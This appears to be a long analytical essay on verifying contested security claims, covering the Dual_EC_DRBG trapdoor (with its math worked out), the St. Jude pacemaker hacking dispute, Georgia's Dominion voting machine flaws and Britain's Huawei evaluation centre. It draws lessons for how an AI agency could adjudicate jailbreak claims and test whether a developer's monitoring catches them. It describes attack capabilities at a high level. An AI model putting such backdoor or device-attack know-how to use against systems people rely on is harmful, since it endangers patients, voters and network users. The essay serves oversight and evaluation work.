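The standard specified two points, P and Q. The generator keeps a secret number s, called its state, and at each step it computes

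output = x(s·Q), without its first 16 bits

next state = x(s·P),

where x( ) means a point's horizontal coordinate. An observer who sees the output can't work out s, so the next state should be unpredictable.

Now suppose that whoever chose the points started with Q, picked a secret number d, and set P = d·Q. That person can take the point behind an output, s·Q, and multiply it by d:

d·(s·Q) = s·(d·Q) = s·P.

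The horizontal coordinate of s·P is the next state, so the person can compute every later output without ever learning s.

The 16 missing bits give little protection. There are only 2^16 = 65,536 ways to fill them in, and about half of those give a point on the curve. The attacker tries each one, predicts the next output and compares it with the real one. A first output of 30 bytes plus two bytes of the next usually leaves one or two candidates, and another byte almost always identifies the right one.

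The same trick works with small numbers if powers replace multiplication on the curve and only the remainder after division by 23 is kept. Let Q be 5 and the secret d be 3. Then P is 5³ = 125, which leaves 10. If the state is 7, the output is 5⁷, which leaves 17, and the next state is 10⁷, which leaves 14. Someone who knows d sees the 17 and computes 17³, which also leaves 14. They now know the next state and can predict the next output, 5¹⁴, which leaves 13. Anyone could find a d this small by trying every possibility, but on the real curve d has about 77 digits.

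### The warning of 2007 and the withdrawal

In August 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, explained this weakness in a short talk at a cryptography conference. They said they weren't accusing NIST of planting it. They couldn't know whether anyone had d, because the standard didn't explain where Q came from. A designer can avoid such suspicions by using a public formula to derive the points from a published starting value, which prevents the designer from planting a relation between them. The standard's appendix let users generate their own points this way, but products that needed government certification had to use the points published in the standard.

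John Kelsey of NIST, who was helping to write the standard, had already asked about Q in 2004. Don Johnson, a consultant on the project, replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key, which implied that a number like d existed. He added that the NSA had "kyboshed" generating Q another way and that he wasn't allowed to discuss it publicly. NIST published the method anyway, and kept it in the standard for six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk.

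In September 2013, the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents from Edward Snowden about an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption. The Times reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered a weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in a NIST standard, and that the NSA had eventually become the standard's sole editor. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the generator. NIST removed it from a revised draft of the standard in April 2014 and published the final version without it in 2015. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly adding a back door.

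The NSA has never admitted having d, and nobody has published it. Michael Wertheimer, a former director of research at the agency, wrote in 2015 that its failure to drop the method after the 2007 talk was "regrettable". He didn't say whether the trapdoor was deliberate, but the secretive origin of Q, Johnson's email and the leaked memos make it likely that it was.

A trapdoor designed so that only the NSA can open it can still put Americans at risk. Rediscovering d is practically impossible, unlike rediscovering an ordinary flaw, but an intruder can replace Q instead. This happened to Juniper Networks, a network equipment maker whose firewalls used Dual_EC_DRBG with a different Q. In December 2015 the company announced that it had found unauthorised code in its software, and outside researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced Q with another value in 2012. The intruder could then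 have decrypted traffic through the firewalls without the NSA's secret, because the structure for a back door was already in place.

### The 2014 review and CAISI

NIST's advisory committee asked a panel of outside experts to examine what had gone wrong. The panel included Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA encryption, and Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton. It reported in July 2014 that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA's expertise and hadn't dealt properly with warnings about the method. It advised NIST to hire more cryptographers, keep better records of its decisions and involve more outside researchers. The panel said NIST could still ask the NSA for advice, but had to be able to assess that advice and reject it.

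US law requires NIST to consult the NSA on some security standards, and the panel suggested that NIST seek changes if this interfered with its independence. Ending the relationship would have deprived NIST of the NSA's expertise, which had helped strengthen an earlier standard. In the 1970s, the NSA changed part of the government's DES encryption standard without explaining why, and many people suspected a back door. Around 1990, academic researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers and found that DES resisted it unusually well. IBM's designers and the NSA had already known about the attack and had protected DES against it. But the NSA had also weakened the same standard by pushing for a short key. Outsiders could see from the start that the key was short, but it took them over a decade to learn that the unexplained change was an improvement.

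CAISI could end up in the position NIST's cryptographers were in. It has far fewer people than the NSA who understand serious attacks, so it has reason to ask for help. Its predecessor set up a taskforce with the NSA and other agencies in November 2024 to test AI for national security risks. If the NSA gave CAISI a list of hacking tasks for judging whether a jailbreak was dangerous, CAISI might run the tasks perfectly without knowing why the agency had picked those and left out others. The list could make a jailbreak look trivial by omitting the tasks on which it worked, or alarming by including tasks that free models could do just as well.

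In such a dispute, CAISI would therefore have to start with Kelsey's question about where the material came from. Its staff could write some of the tasks themselves, choose others at random from the NSA's, and check whether the two sets gave the same result. For tasks that have to stay secret, CAISI could publish a digital fingerprint of the list before testing begins, so that neither agency could change it unnoticed afterwards. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal a biased selection, so someone outside both agencies who has a clearance would still have to read the list.

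Outsiders found the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the whole method. They could not make NIST act on it, and NIST waited until the Snowden documents became public. The NSA's AI benchmarks are classified, so outside researchers like Shumow and Ferguson would have nothing to examine.

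## The St. Jude pacemaker dispute of 2016 and 2017

Unlike the outsiders who warned NIST about Dual_EC_DRBG, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can inspect a medical device maker's files and force it to correct or withdraw a product. The FDA used these powers after a security company claimed in August 2016 that hackers could attack St. Jude Medical's heart implants. The people behind the claim stood to profit if investors believed it.

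### MedSec's findings and Muddy Waters' bet

The security company, MedSec, had studied pacemakers and implantable defibrillators from several manufacturers and thought St. Jude's were by far the worst protected. A pacemaker keeps the heart beating at the right rate, and a defibrillator can also give a shock to correct a dangerous rhythm. St. Jude's implants communicated by radio with Merlin@home, a bedside monitor that sent data to St. Jude, and with a programmer, the machine doctors use to change an implant's settings.

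MedSec took its findings to Muddy Waters rather than to St. Jude. Muddy Waters is known for short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. It agreed to pay MedSec a licensing fee and a percentage of any profits, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

Muddy Waters published its report on August 25, 2016. The text, reposted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Muddy Waters Is Short St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)*, describes one attack that drained an implant's battery and another, a "crash" attack, that made the implant malfunction, apparently including by pacing the heart at a dangerous rate. Muddy Waters said the attacks worked within about 50 feet, and that low-level hackers could exploit the main flaws using monitors sold on eBay for $35 or less. It also said a very large-scale attack was theoretically possible. It saw a strong possibility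 that St. Jude would have to recall products that brought in 46% of its revenue and stop selling them for at least two years.

MedSec and Muddy Waters also explained in the report that MedSec hadn't gone to the company because they doubted that St. Jude would put patients before profits. They doubted it because the Department of Homeland Security had looked into the security of St. Jude's devices in 2014 and the flaws were still there. They left out the technical details that an attacker would need and promised a version of the report to the FDA and Homeland Security.

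St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10% that day, according to Pressman's *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say* (2016). On August 26 the company called the report "false and misleading" in a statement printed by MPO (2016), and said that independent third parties had confirmed the security of its devices. It also objected that MedSec had tested older monitors, that the radio range was about seven feet, and that a screenshot offered as proof of the crash attack showed an implant working normally, according to Newmarker's *St. Jude, Activist Investor Lock Horns Over Cybersecurity Report* (2016). On September 7 St. Jude sued for defamation, seeking damages and any profits the defendants had made, as MPR News' *St. Jude sues short-seller over heart device allegations* (2016) reports.

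St. Jude also had a lot of money at stake. It had agreed to sell itself to Abbott Laboratories for $25 billion, and Muddy Waters thought the disclosure could stop the sale. The sale went through anyway in January 2017 (Fortune, 2017).

### Michigan's test of the screenshot

A team from the University of Michigan published the first outside test on August 30. The team examined the disputed screenshot, which showed error messages on a device programmer after a supposed crash attack.

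The University of Michigan's *Correlation is Not Causation* describes how researchers set a defibrillator of the same model to 40 pulses a minute and connected it to an oscilloscope instead of a heart. The programming device displayed the same three alerts while the oscilloscope showed the implant pacing normally. Two of the alerts meant that wires weren't touching heart tissue, and the third was a reaction to electrical noise. Kevin Fu, the computer scientist who spoke for the team, compared Muddy Waters' mistake to forgetting to plug in a keyboard and blaming hackers.

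The test showed that the screenshot was not evidence of an attack. It couldn't show that the attack failed, because the team hadn't run it and Muddy Waters had withheld the details needed to do so. In the University of Michigan's *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (2016), Fu called the hacking report inconclusive and said he wasn't calling it false. Pressman's headline, that the report was flawed, was fair about the screenshot but could easily have led readers to think that Michigan had also refuted the battery attack.

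The university said its researchers had no financial relationship with St. Jude, MedSec or Muddy Waters. Fu, however, had a commercial interest in the field as a co-founder of a medical security startup.

### Bishop Fox's examination for the defendants

Muddy Waters and MedSec hired Bishop Fox, a security consultancy, to give expert evidence in the lawsuit. Its report, *Preliminary Expert Report of Carl D. Livitt*, is dated October 23, 2016. Two of the firm's consultants, one of them also a doctor, worked with four outside specialists at MedSec's Miami offices from September 26 to 29. Livitt returned with a colleague on October 17.

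They followed MedSec's instructions, used devices that MedSec supplied, and did no research of their own, which Livitt says kept them impartial. This was a reasonable way to test whether the attacks could be reproduced, but it let MedSec choose both the attacks and the implants. They took at least one useful precaution, repeating the emergency shock attack with a different defibrillator and a monitor whose tamper-evident seal was intact when they received it.

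The attack worked. The programmer's log recorded that the defibrillator had charged to more than 845 volts and delivered the shock, although the team didn't have the leads to measure it directly. The team also used a monitor to switch off all of a defibrillator's treatment, drain a battery, and deliver a shock timed to cause ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that can lead to cardiac arrest. An attacker who switched off the treatment before delivering that shock could leave the patient with an implant that wouldn't treat the fibrillation.

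St. Jude had told the court that Merlin@home monitors couldn't change an implant's treatment settings. Livitt called this claim "demonstrably false". The implants accepted a secret code that let anyone who knew it skip the cryptographic checks and issue commands. Livitt thought someone with access to a programmer could find this backdoor fairly easily.

The crash attack was much less consistent. One attempt on a defibrillator had no effect, and the programmer temporarily couldn't contact it after two others. A pacemaker stopped answering by radio after 661 rounds of the attack and, according to MedSec, took about ten days to recover. It still responded to a short-range wand and otherwise seemed to work. The pacing pulses from both devices became much weaker, dropping from about 4 volts to 0.28 in the defibrillator, but neither device was connected to a patient. Livitt didn't know why the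 pulses had weakened, and he said he lacked the evidence to judge whether the attack could permanently disable an implant.

Neither side gave the correct range for the attacks. Bishop Fox measured 10 feet and calculated that extra antennas could extend the range to about 45 feet. Livitt also thought a large-scale attack was plausible, but he based this on his experience of breaking into other companies and hadn't examined St. Jude's network. His overall conclusion that the claims were "by and large, accurate" is well supported for the shocks and the battery attack but not for the crash attack.

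### What the government confirmed

The FDA confirmed on August 26 that it had joined an investigation with Homeland Security, according to Star Tribune's *FDA joins investigation into security of St. Jude medical devices* (2016). Homeland Security contributed through ICS-CERT, its emergency team for industrial control systems, whose work CISA later took over.

The agencies published their first findings on January 9, 2017, the same day St. Jude released a patch. CISA's *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017) credits MedSec with finding that the monitor and St. Jude's website didn't verify each other's identity, so an attacker between them could read or alter what they sent. ICS-CERT scored the flaw 8.9 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale.

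This flaw was serious, but it was not one of the two attacks Muddy Waters had described. *FDA, DHS Find Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in St. Jude Heart Devices* (Mezher, 2017) reports that MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, said other serious flaws remained. ICS-CERT acknowledged that it was still working on more flaws.

CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) confirmed the battery attack on August 29, 2017, a year after the original report. It lists three flaws, again credited to MedSec. A nearby attacker could get past a pacemaker's authentication and send it commands (severity score 7.5), or drain its battery by repeatedly waking its radio (5.3). Some models also sent patient information without encryption (3.1).

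ICS-CERT rated all three attacks as complex. Rating the first as simple would have been closer to Muddy Waters' claim that low-level hackers could carry out such attacks, and would have raised its CVSS score from 7.5 to 8.8.

| Claim of August 2016 | Livitt, October 2016 | ICS-CERT, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can send commands to an implant | Reproduced, including shocks | Confirmed for pacemakers |
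| An attacker can drain the battery | Reproduced | Confirmed for pacemakers |
| A crash attack makes implants malfunction | Lost radio contact; lasting damage unproven | Not in either advisory |
| The range is about 50 feet | 10 feet measured, 45 calculated | "Nearby"; no distance given |
| Low-level hackers could do it | Control of the monitor fairly easy to get | High skill needed |
| A very large attack is possible | Plausible, but network not tested | Remote flaw confirmed; no finding on a mass attack |

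### What the FDA found in the company's files

FDA investigators inspected the company's plant in Sylmar, California, from February 7 to 17, 2017. FDA's *Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.)* (2017), a warning letter dated April 12, describes their findings.

St. Jude had commissioned an outside security assessment, dated April 2, 2014. The assessors found that an attacker could exploit a universal unlock code built into the defibrillators, and concluded that the company hadn't adequately controlled several other risks. In its own risk assessments, the company nevertheless rated the remaining risks as acceptable. The unlock code appears to be the backdoor that Bishop Fox described, so St. Jude had apparently been warned about it more than two years before it sued. Its August 2016 statement about independent third parties may have referred to other assessments, but it gave the public a much better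 impression of the devices' security than this one would have.

The inspectors also found that St. Jude had not fully tested the monitor's network ports, which were supposed to open only to authorised equipment. The company had checked that the ports opened for this equipment, but not that they stayed closed to everything else.

St. Jude handled the Muddy Waters report no better. It began releasing a fix in December 2016 but approved the formal request for corrective action only on February 7, 2017, the day the inspection began. It hadn't confirmed that anyone had fully investigated the cause or that tests of the fix were complete.

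Much of the letter concerns a battery defect unrelated to hacking. Clusters of lithium could short-circuit the batteries in some defibrillators, and at least one patient had died. The company gave its medical advisers figures only for "confirmed" cases, although its supplier had found evidence of short circuits in "unconfirmed" cases too. This made the risk look much smaller than it was. An outside tester with a few second-hand devices couldn't have discovered this, because the evidence was in the company's records of returned implants.

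### The recall of 465,000 pacemakers

The FDA approved new pacemaker software on August 23, 2017, and treated the update as a recall, according to CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* (2017). The recall covered 465,000 devices in the United States. Patients kept their pacemakers and had the software updated at a clinic in about three minutes (American Hospital Association, 2017). The FDA knew of no patients harmed by hackers. Abbott extended the update to defibrillators in April 2018.

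Muddy Waters correctly predicted a recall, but was wrong about the two years without sales. Abbott's experience with earlier updates suggested that the new one would make about 0.003% of devices stop working completely, or roughly 14 if every patient had the update. The FDA therefore left the decision to patients and their doctors. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients had the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures.

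### Why the FDA's finding held, and what it cost

A company can argue with a short seller's report for years, but it needs the FDA's approval to sell its products. In its warning letter, the FDA threatened to seize products, seek court orders and impose fines, and said it wouldn't approve certain new devices until the company corrected the violations. CAISI has no comparable power over AI developers. ICS-CERT also helped the FDA with the computer security, and both agencies published their conclusions under their own names.

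The FDA had approved these devices, so it might have preferred not to find them unsafe. That makes its findings against them more credible. But the advisories don't describe any government tests. According to them, St. Jude validated the January flaw and an unnamed security firm checked the repairs. Outsiders therefore couldn't examine the evidence, and they never learned what the agencies thought of the crash attack.

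The investigation was also slow. Patients waited 137 days from Muddy Waters' report to the first advisories, and doctors gave them conflicting advice in the meantime. Hemal Nayak, a cardiologist on MedSec's board, told his patients to unplug their monitors. Thomas Crawford, the cardiologist on the Michigan team, said patients should keep using them because home monitoring reduces medical complications. The FDA gave the same advice in October. Patients who unplugged their monitors lost that benefit. Unless they plugged them back in, they also missed the January patch, which was delivered through the monitor's connection.

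The lawsuit also kept some of the evidence private. Matthew Green, a cryptographer on the Bishop Fox team, writes in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical* that the legal dispute was part of the reason he hadn't been able to describe the work in Miami. The case was still running in September 2017, according to Medtech Insight's *Despite US FDA Alert, Abbott-Muddy Waters Lawsuit Continues* (2017). Abbott later settled it, so no court ruled on whether the claims were true.

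### The testers' motive

A short seller profits when a share price falls, whether or not the bad news is true, and it may not have to wait for anyone to check. Muddy Waters Research says, in the current terms on its page for *STJ*, that it starts closing most of its position as soon as it publishes. A short seller still has some reason to be accurate, because a firm that invents flaws will lose lawsuits and investors will stop believing it.

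Each side's errors fit its financial motives quite well. MedSec's main technical findings were sound, but Muddy Waters overstated the points most likely to frighten investors, including the range and ease of the attacks and the length of any sales ban. St. Jude, which had the sale of the company to protect, erred toward understating the risk. It therefore made sense to be sceptical of both sides' claims about severity, but only a test could show whether a $35 monitor could make a defibrillator give a shock.

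The FDA kept the two issues apart. Suzanne Schwartz, the FDA official responsible for cybersecurity, told Reuters that it took such allegations very seriously "regardless of the way a vulnerability comes to our attention" (quoted by Fox News). Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA investigates St. Jude Medical's cardiac devices for potential security flaws* reports that she also criticised the testers for ignoring draft guidance that encouraged researchers to work with manufacturers. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, but an adjudicator could likewise test the bypass regardless of what Amazon stood to gain.

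St. Jude had already played down one set of outside findings, so MedSec had a better excuse for avoiding the company than any outsider could have known in 2016. But that doesn't explain why MedSec went to an investor. It could have privately given the FDA and ICS-CERT the full technical details, and patients might then have learned of the flaws and the first patch on the same day.

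## The Dominion voting machine dispute in Georgia

Once government specialists had confirmed the flaws in St. Jude's implants, the FDA could force the company to repair them. CISA, which later took over those specialists' work, confirmed nine flaws in Georgia's voting machines in June 2022 but had no power to make the state fix them. Dominion Voting Systems, which made the machines, had paid for another expert opinion, which state officials used to argue that the flaws didn't matter.

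### A court-ordered examination

Almost everyone who votes in person in Georgia uses Dominion's ImageCast X. Voters choose candidates on a touchscreen, and the machine prints a paper ballot showing their choices as text and as a QR code. The scanner that counts the ballots reads only the QR code, which voters can't check.

A group of voters had been suing the state over its voting technology since 2017, in Curling v. Raffensperger. (Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state, oversees its elections.) In September 2020, Judge Amy Totenberg allowed them to have a machine tested. They chose J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and Drew Springall of Auburn University.

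According to a 2023 blog post by Halderman, the researchers had to keep their findings confidential and work under continuous video monitoring. In return, they received a machine and a scanner set up as they would be for a real election, with the access cards and passwords that poll workers use. They spent about 12 person-weeks on the tests and filed a 96-page report on July 1, 2021.

The most serious flaw involved the file that lists the races and candidates. Before each election, county staff prepare this file on a central computer and copy it to every voting machine with USB sticks. The ImageCast X unpacked the file without properly checking where its contents would go, so a doctored file could overwrite the machine's software. An attacker who got into the central computer once could therefore infect every machine in the county without touching any of them.

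Other attacks required physical access to a machine. The researchers forged a technician's card that would unlock any ImageCast X in Georgia, and a voter's card that would print unlimited ballots. They found that someone could plug in a keyboard, exit the voting program and install other software. An intruder could also use a text editor left on the machine to rewrite its logs.

An infected machine could alter a vote by changing only the QR code, but a hand count of the printed text would expose this. If the machine also changed the text to match, every record would show the same wrong vote, and only the voter could notice the error.

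### Who could read the sealed report

Totenberg sealed the report because she was concerned that someone could use it to hack an election, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Raffensperger's lawyers received it immediately. Dominion had to wait until December 2021, when the court told the parties to share it so the company could start repairs. In February 2022, at the plaintiffs' request, the court let the researchers send the report to CISA because parts of 16 other states used the same machine.

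The seal kept instructions for attacking elections from the public, but it also kept the report from the manufacturer for five months and from the federal government's specialists for seven. Totenberg could have avoided most of that delay by letting both read it in confidence as soon as the researchers filed it. The seal also depended on people obeying it, and the plaintiffs later accused Dominion of breaking the court's order by giving the report to the experts it had hired.

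### CISA's advisory

*Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X* (CISA, 2022), announced on June 3, lists nine flaws, credits Halderman and Springall with reporting them, and gives each a number in the public CVE catalogue. They include the flaws behind the doctored election file and the forged cards, and the machine's reliance on its own software to confirm that the software is genuine. To exploit the flaws, an attacker would need physical access to a machine, access to the county's central computer, or a way to alter files before staff loaded them.

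CISA wrote that the flaws "should be mitigated as soon as possible" and recommended 13 precautions, such as installing Dominion's updates, guarding the machines, and auditing the printed text on ballots. It had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws in an election.

A lack of evidence of exploitation would mean little by itself, since some of these flaws let an attacker hide. But in 2020 Georgia recounted every presidential ballot by hand using the printed text, which would have exposed any change to the QR codes large enough to affect the result. The recount couldn't have exposed machines that also changed the text, though Halderman knew of no evidence that this had happened either.

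The advisory doesn't describe how CISA checked the flaws or score their severity, so outsiders had to trust CISA's judgement. It also covers only the software versions the researchers had, because other versions, CISA reported, "were not able to be tested". It cites Dominion for the statement that later versions fixed the flaws. A year later, Halderman wrote that neither he nor, as far as he knew, CISA had access to the new software.

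### MITRE's answer to a different question

Dominion's lawyers hired MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE catalogue for the government. MITRE's *Independent Technical Review* (2022) explains that its team had the sealed report and Dominion's manuals, but no voting machine and none of the researchers' attack software. The team therefore assumed that the attacks worked as described and asked whether anyone could use them to change the outcome of a Georgia election.

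MITRE rated six attacks for difficulty, time, scale and the chance of detection, and judged all six "operationally infeasible". It found that five would affect too few votes, since a single machine handles about 225 ballots. This is fair for a statewide race, though a few dozen votes can decide a local one. The sixth, through the county's central computer, could reach thousands of ballots, but MITRE thought access controls would stop it.

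| | Halderman and Springall | CISA | MITRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working for | The plaintiffs | The federal government | Dominion |
| Access | A machine, a scanner, cards and passwords | The sealed report; its own checks not described | The sealed report and Dominion's manuals |
| Main question | What can an attacker do to the machine? | Are the flaws real, and what should officials do? | Could an attack change an election despite the safeguards around the machine? |
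| Answer | Alter votes, possibly across a county | Nine flaws; act as soon as possible | Operationally infeasible |

MITRE did not strictly contradict CISA about the flaws, because a machine can have a serious flaw that nobody can reach. On the four questions that divide testers and AI developers, MITRE assumed the flaws could be reproduced and disputed what an attacker would gain.

State officials blurred this distinction. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Setting the Election Security Record Straight* dismisses the risks Halderman identified as "theoretical and imaginary" and cites MITRE in support. In the office's *Raffensperger Update to MITRE Report* (2023), Raffensperger claimed that MITRE had confirmed that "voting machines do not flip votes", although MITRE had assumed that infected machines could flip them.

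### Whether the safeguards worked

MITRE's conclusion depends on an assumption, stated in a footnote to its summary, that there is "strict and effective controlled access" to Dominion's hardware and software. Its list of safeguards came largely from CISA's recommendations. For each safeguard, MITRE cited Georgia laws, election rules and official checklists that called for it, but it doesn't report inspecting any county to see whether staff followed them.

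Security had already failed badly in at least one county. In early 2021, election insiders in Coffee County repeatedly let outsiders use its central election computer and voting equipment over several weeks. The outsiders copied the ImageCast X software and distributed it widely. More than a year later, in the spring of 2022, MITRE rated obtaining this software as highly difficult. A new election director in Coffee County said his predecessor had kept the equipment in a room with a leaking roof and an unlocked outside door.

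*Voting experts warn of ‘serious threats’ for 2024* (Cassidy, 2023) reports that allies of former President Trump had sought voting software in several states, and that nearly two dozen experts and organisations asked for a federal investigation. An attacker who has the software can develop and test an attack in private, but still has to get the attack onto the machines before an election. The insiders in Coffee County had also provided that kind of access.

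MITRE may not have known the details of the breach when it did its analysis. But the assumption was risky anyway, because Georgia has 159 counties. Even if each had a 99% chance of keeping intruders out during an election cycle, the chance that all of them would succeed is

0.99^159 ≈ 20%,

assuming the counties' risks are independent. One breach would not necessarily change a statewide result, but "infeasible" is too strong a word for an attack that depends on a single careless or dishonest official.

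MITRE also relied on audits, which it said could detect five of the six attacks. Georgia's rules call for a risk-limiting audit after general elections in even-numbered years, in which officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result. Georgia's risk limit is 10%, so if the reported winner is wrong, the audit has at least a 90% chance of revealing the mistake, provided the printed text on the ballots is correct. But the state required an audit of only one contest every two years.

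If malware changed the text as well, an audit would find nothing. MITRE acknowledged this and said it didn't have enough information to judge whether such an attack could change an election, so its verdict of "operationally infeasible" doesn't cover it.

Voters would have to catch that attack themselves. Halderman's group once ran a mock election in which the machines changed one vote on every ballot, and about 6% of participants reported an error. Georgia had about 5 million votes in the 2020 presidential election. A 0.5% margin would be 25,000 votes, which malware could erase by switching 12,500. If 6% of the affected voters complained, officials would receive about 750 complaints from 2,656 precincts, roughly one for every three or four. They would find it hard to tell these complaints from ones caused by voters' own mistakes.

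More than 25 security experts wrote to MITRE's chief executive in June 2023, asking him to retract the report. Halderman called the report "dangerously mistaken" because states might rely on it to delay repairs. MITRE was right that a laboratory attack doesn't show how easily someone could change a real election, but it had a weak basis for ruling out a real attack because it had tested neither the machines nor the precautions around them.

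A similar dispute could arise over a jailbreak. A developer might accept that a technique works but argue that its monitoring would catch anyone who tried it. An adjudicator could check this by running the attack from an ordinary account with the monitoring switched on, instead of relying on the developer's description of it.

### The unsealing and the missing update

By spring 2023, the plaintiffs, Raffensperger, Dominion and CISA all wanted the report made public. A group of computer security experts argued in Freedom to Tinker's *Unsealing the Halderman report would be Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure* (2023) that secrecy harms users once a vendor has had a reasonable time to fix its product. Totenberg released both reports in June but kept a few technical details secret, as Halderman and Springall had proposed.

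The experts' argument usually assumes that users can install the repair. Dominion had produced one, and the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which certifies voting systems, approved it in March 2023. But Raffensperger had announced that Georgia wouldn't install it until after the 2024 presidential election. Publication therefore helped other states understand why they should update, but it also gave attackers some information about machines that Georgia was still using. Attackers probably learned less from it than they would have in 2021, because outsiders now had the software and could look for the flaws themselves.

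Instead of installing the update, Georgia planned "health checks" to confirm that nobody had altered the software. According to Halderman, these checks relied on the machine to report on its own software, which CISA had listed as one of the nine flaws. An infected machine could give the expected answer.

Federally accredited laboratories had repeatedly tested the ImageCast X for certification and missed the flaws, and the EAC said that none of the flaws violated its requirements. EAC (2022) said its new standards would require penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system.

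State officials had practical reasons to delay the update. They estimated that updating machines statewide would take months and cost $15 million (Groves, 2026, *State Election Board pressures secretary of state to update voting machines*). The legislature never funded it because it planned to replace the system. Changing tens of thousands of machines shortly before an election could also have introduced new errors. That risk was a good reason not to update in October 2024, but a weaker one in the spring of 2023, about 18 months before the election.

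By September 2026 the state still hadn't installed the update. Groves reports that a Princeton researcher had recently used AI to exploit a known privacy weakness and work out, with high confidence, how more than 2,200 people in two counties had voted. The researcher needed only public election records. MITRE had considered a different attack, in which a dishonest poll worker copies a scanner's memory card to link voters to their ballots, and concluded that it wouldn't be possible in most precincts. Judgements about what attackers can do in practice can quickly go out of date, even if the machines stay the same.

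### The ruling of 2025

The plaintiffs had asked Totenberg to stop Georgia from using the machines as its standard way of voting. As one alternative, they asked her to order the precautions CISA had recommended, which would have made the agency's advice legally binding. She held a 17-day trial in January 2024, at which Halderman restarted a machine in a less protected mode by sticking a ballpoint pen into the back.

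On March 31, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia dismissed the case in its *Opinion and Order* because the plaintiffs lacked standing. A federal court can rule on a claim only if the plaintiffs show an injury to a legally protected interest. The plaintiffs argued that they couldn't verify the QR codes on their ballots and that checking a ballot twice was a burden, but Judge Totenberg held that neither was such an injury. She therefore made no findings of fact about the machines, although she wrote that the plaintiffs had identified "substantial concerns" about the machines' security.

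The next day, Raffensperger called the decision "one more resounding vindication of Georgia's elections" (Georgia Secretary of State, 2025). The state had won the case, but the court had not decided whether the state's machines were secure. Seven years of litigation had still produced the best evidence about the ImageCast X, because the court could compel access to one.

### Expert advice without the power to enforce it

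CISA confirmed the findings of researchers working for one side of a lawsuit, which made the findings harder to dismiss as partisan, and it warned the other states that used the machine. But it could examine the report only after a judge agreed, and it could only advise Georgia. The state's lawmakers and officials decided whether to pay for the repair and when to install it.

A 2024 Georgia law set July 2026 as the end date for using QR codes to count votes. In June 2026, lawmakers postponed the change until 2028, according to ABC News' *Georgia’s QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms* (2026).

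In the autumn of 2026, Georgia's divided, Republican-controlled State Election Board voted to require the update and to send copies of the machines' hard drives to the federal departments of Justice and Homeland Security, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election board votes to change software for voting machines* (2026). The patch itself was free, so most of the $15 million was presumably for installing it. Raffensperger's office had already said that the board had no authority over the update.

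The board's director also asked the Trump administration to intervene, less than two weeks before early voting began. The board's only Democrat called the request a "bad-faith attempt" to prepare a challenge to results that Republicans might not like (Groves, 2026, *Georgia board asks Trump administration to investigate voting machines*). Trump's supporters had falsely claimed that manipulated machines tainted the 2020 election, so many people were bound to distrust an investigation by his administration, whatever it found.

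The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had already commissioned one such investigation. KQ2, a local broadcaster, reports that the office contacted Mojave Research in the spring of 2025 and hired it to analyse a Dominion machine from Puerto Rico. Mojave had never tested election systems. Its chief executive, Jason Wareham, said that the company did the work in his basement in six weeks and delivered its report that July. The report was still secret in August 2026. Wareham also said that a group of Trump allies close to the White House was dissatisfied because he wouldn't declare that Trump had won in 2020. Neither his critics nor his supporters can check his account against the report until the government publishes it.

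## The Huawei evaluation centre in Britain

CISA confirmed the flaws in Georgia's voting machines once, and it couldn't test other versions of the software. Britain set up a more permanent arrangement for Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker. From 2010, a laboratory in Oxfordshire examined the products Huawei sold to British phone and broadband companies. GCHQ guided the work, but Huawei owned the laboratory and, according to ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Fears over BT and Chinese Kit* (2013), funded it entirely.

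### Why Huawei employed the examiners

BT, which runs much of Britain's telephone network, signed a contract with Huawei in 2005 as part of a £10 billion upgrade. The parliamentary Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013) criticised officials for not raising the security risks with ministers until 2006. The intelligence services had warned that China might use weaknesses in the equipment to intercept or disrupt traffic, and that such an attack would be very hard to detect.

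The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010. Its staff need the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Huawei gives them equipment and source code, and they build copies of telecom operators' networks to test. GCHQ supervised the technical work until 2016, when its new defensive arm, the NCSC, took over. The NCSC, which now also advises on AI safeguards, approved the yearly plan and wanted the centre to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

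The parliamentary committee called this a "self-policing arrangement" that was unlikely to provide enough assurance, according to Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei’s cyber security unit, "the Cell"*. It wanted GCHQ to employ the staff, but Kim Darroch, the prime minister's National Security Adviser, disagreed in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). He accepted that the arrangement appeared to create conflicts of interest. But he said Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would make it harder to show their code to outsiders. He added that GCHQ might expose taxpayers to legal claims if it came between Huawei and its customers.

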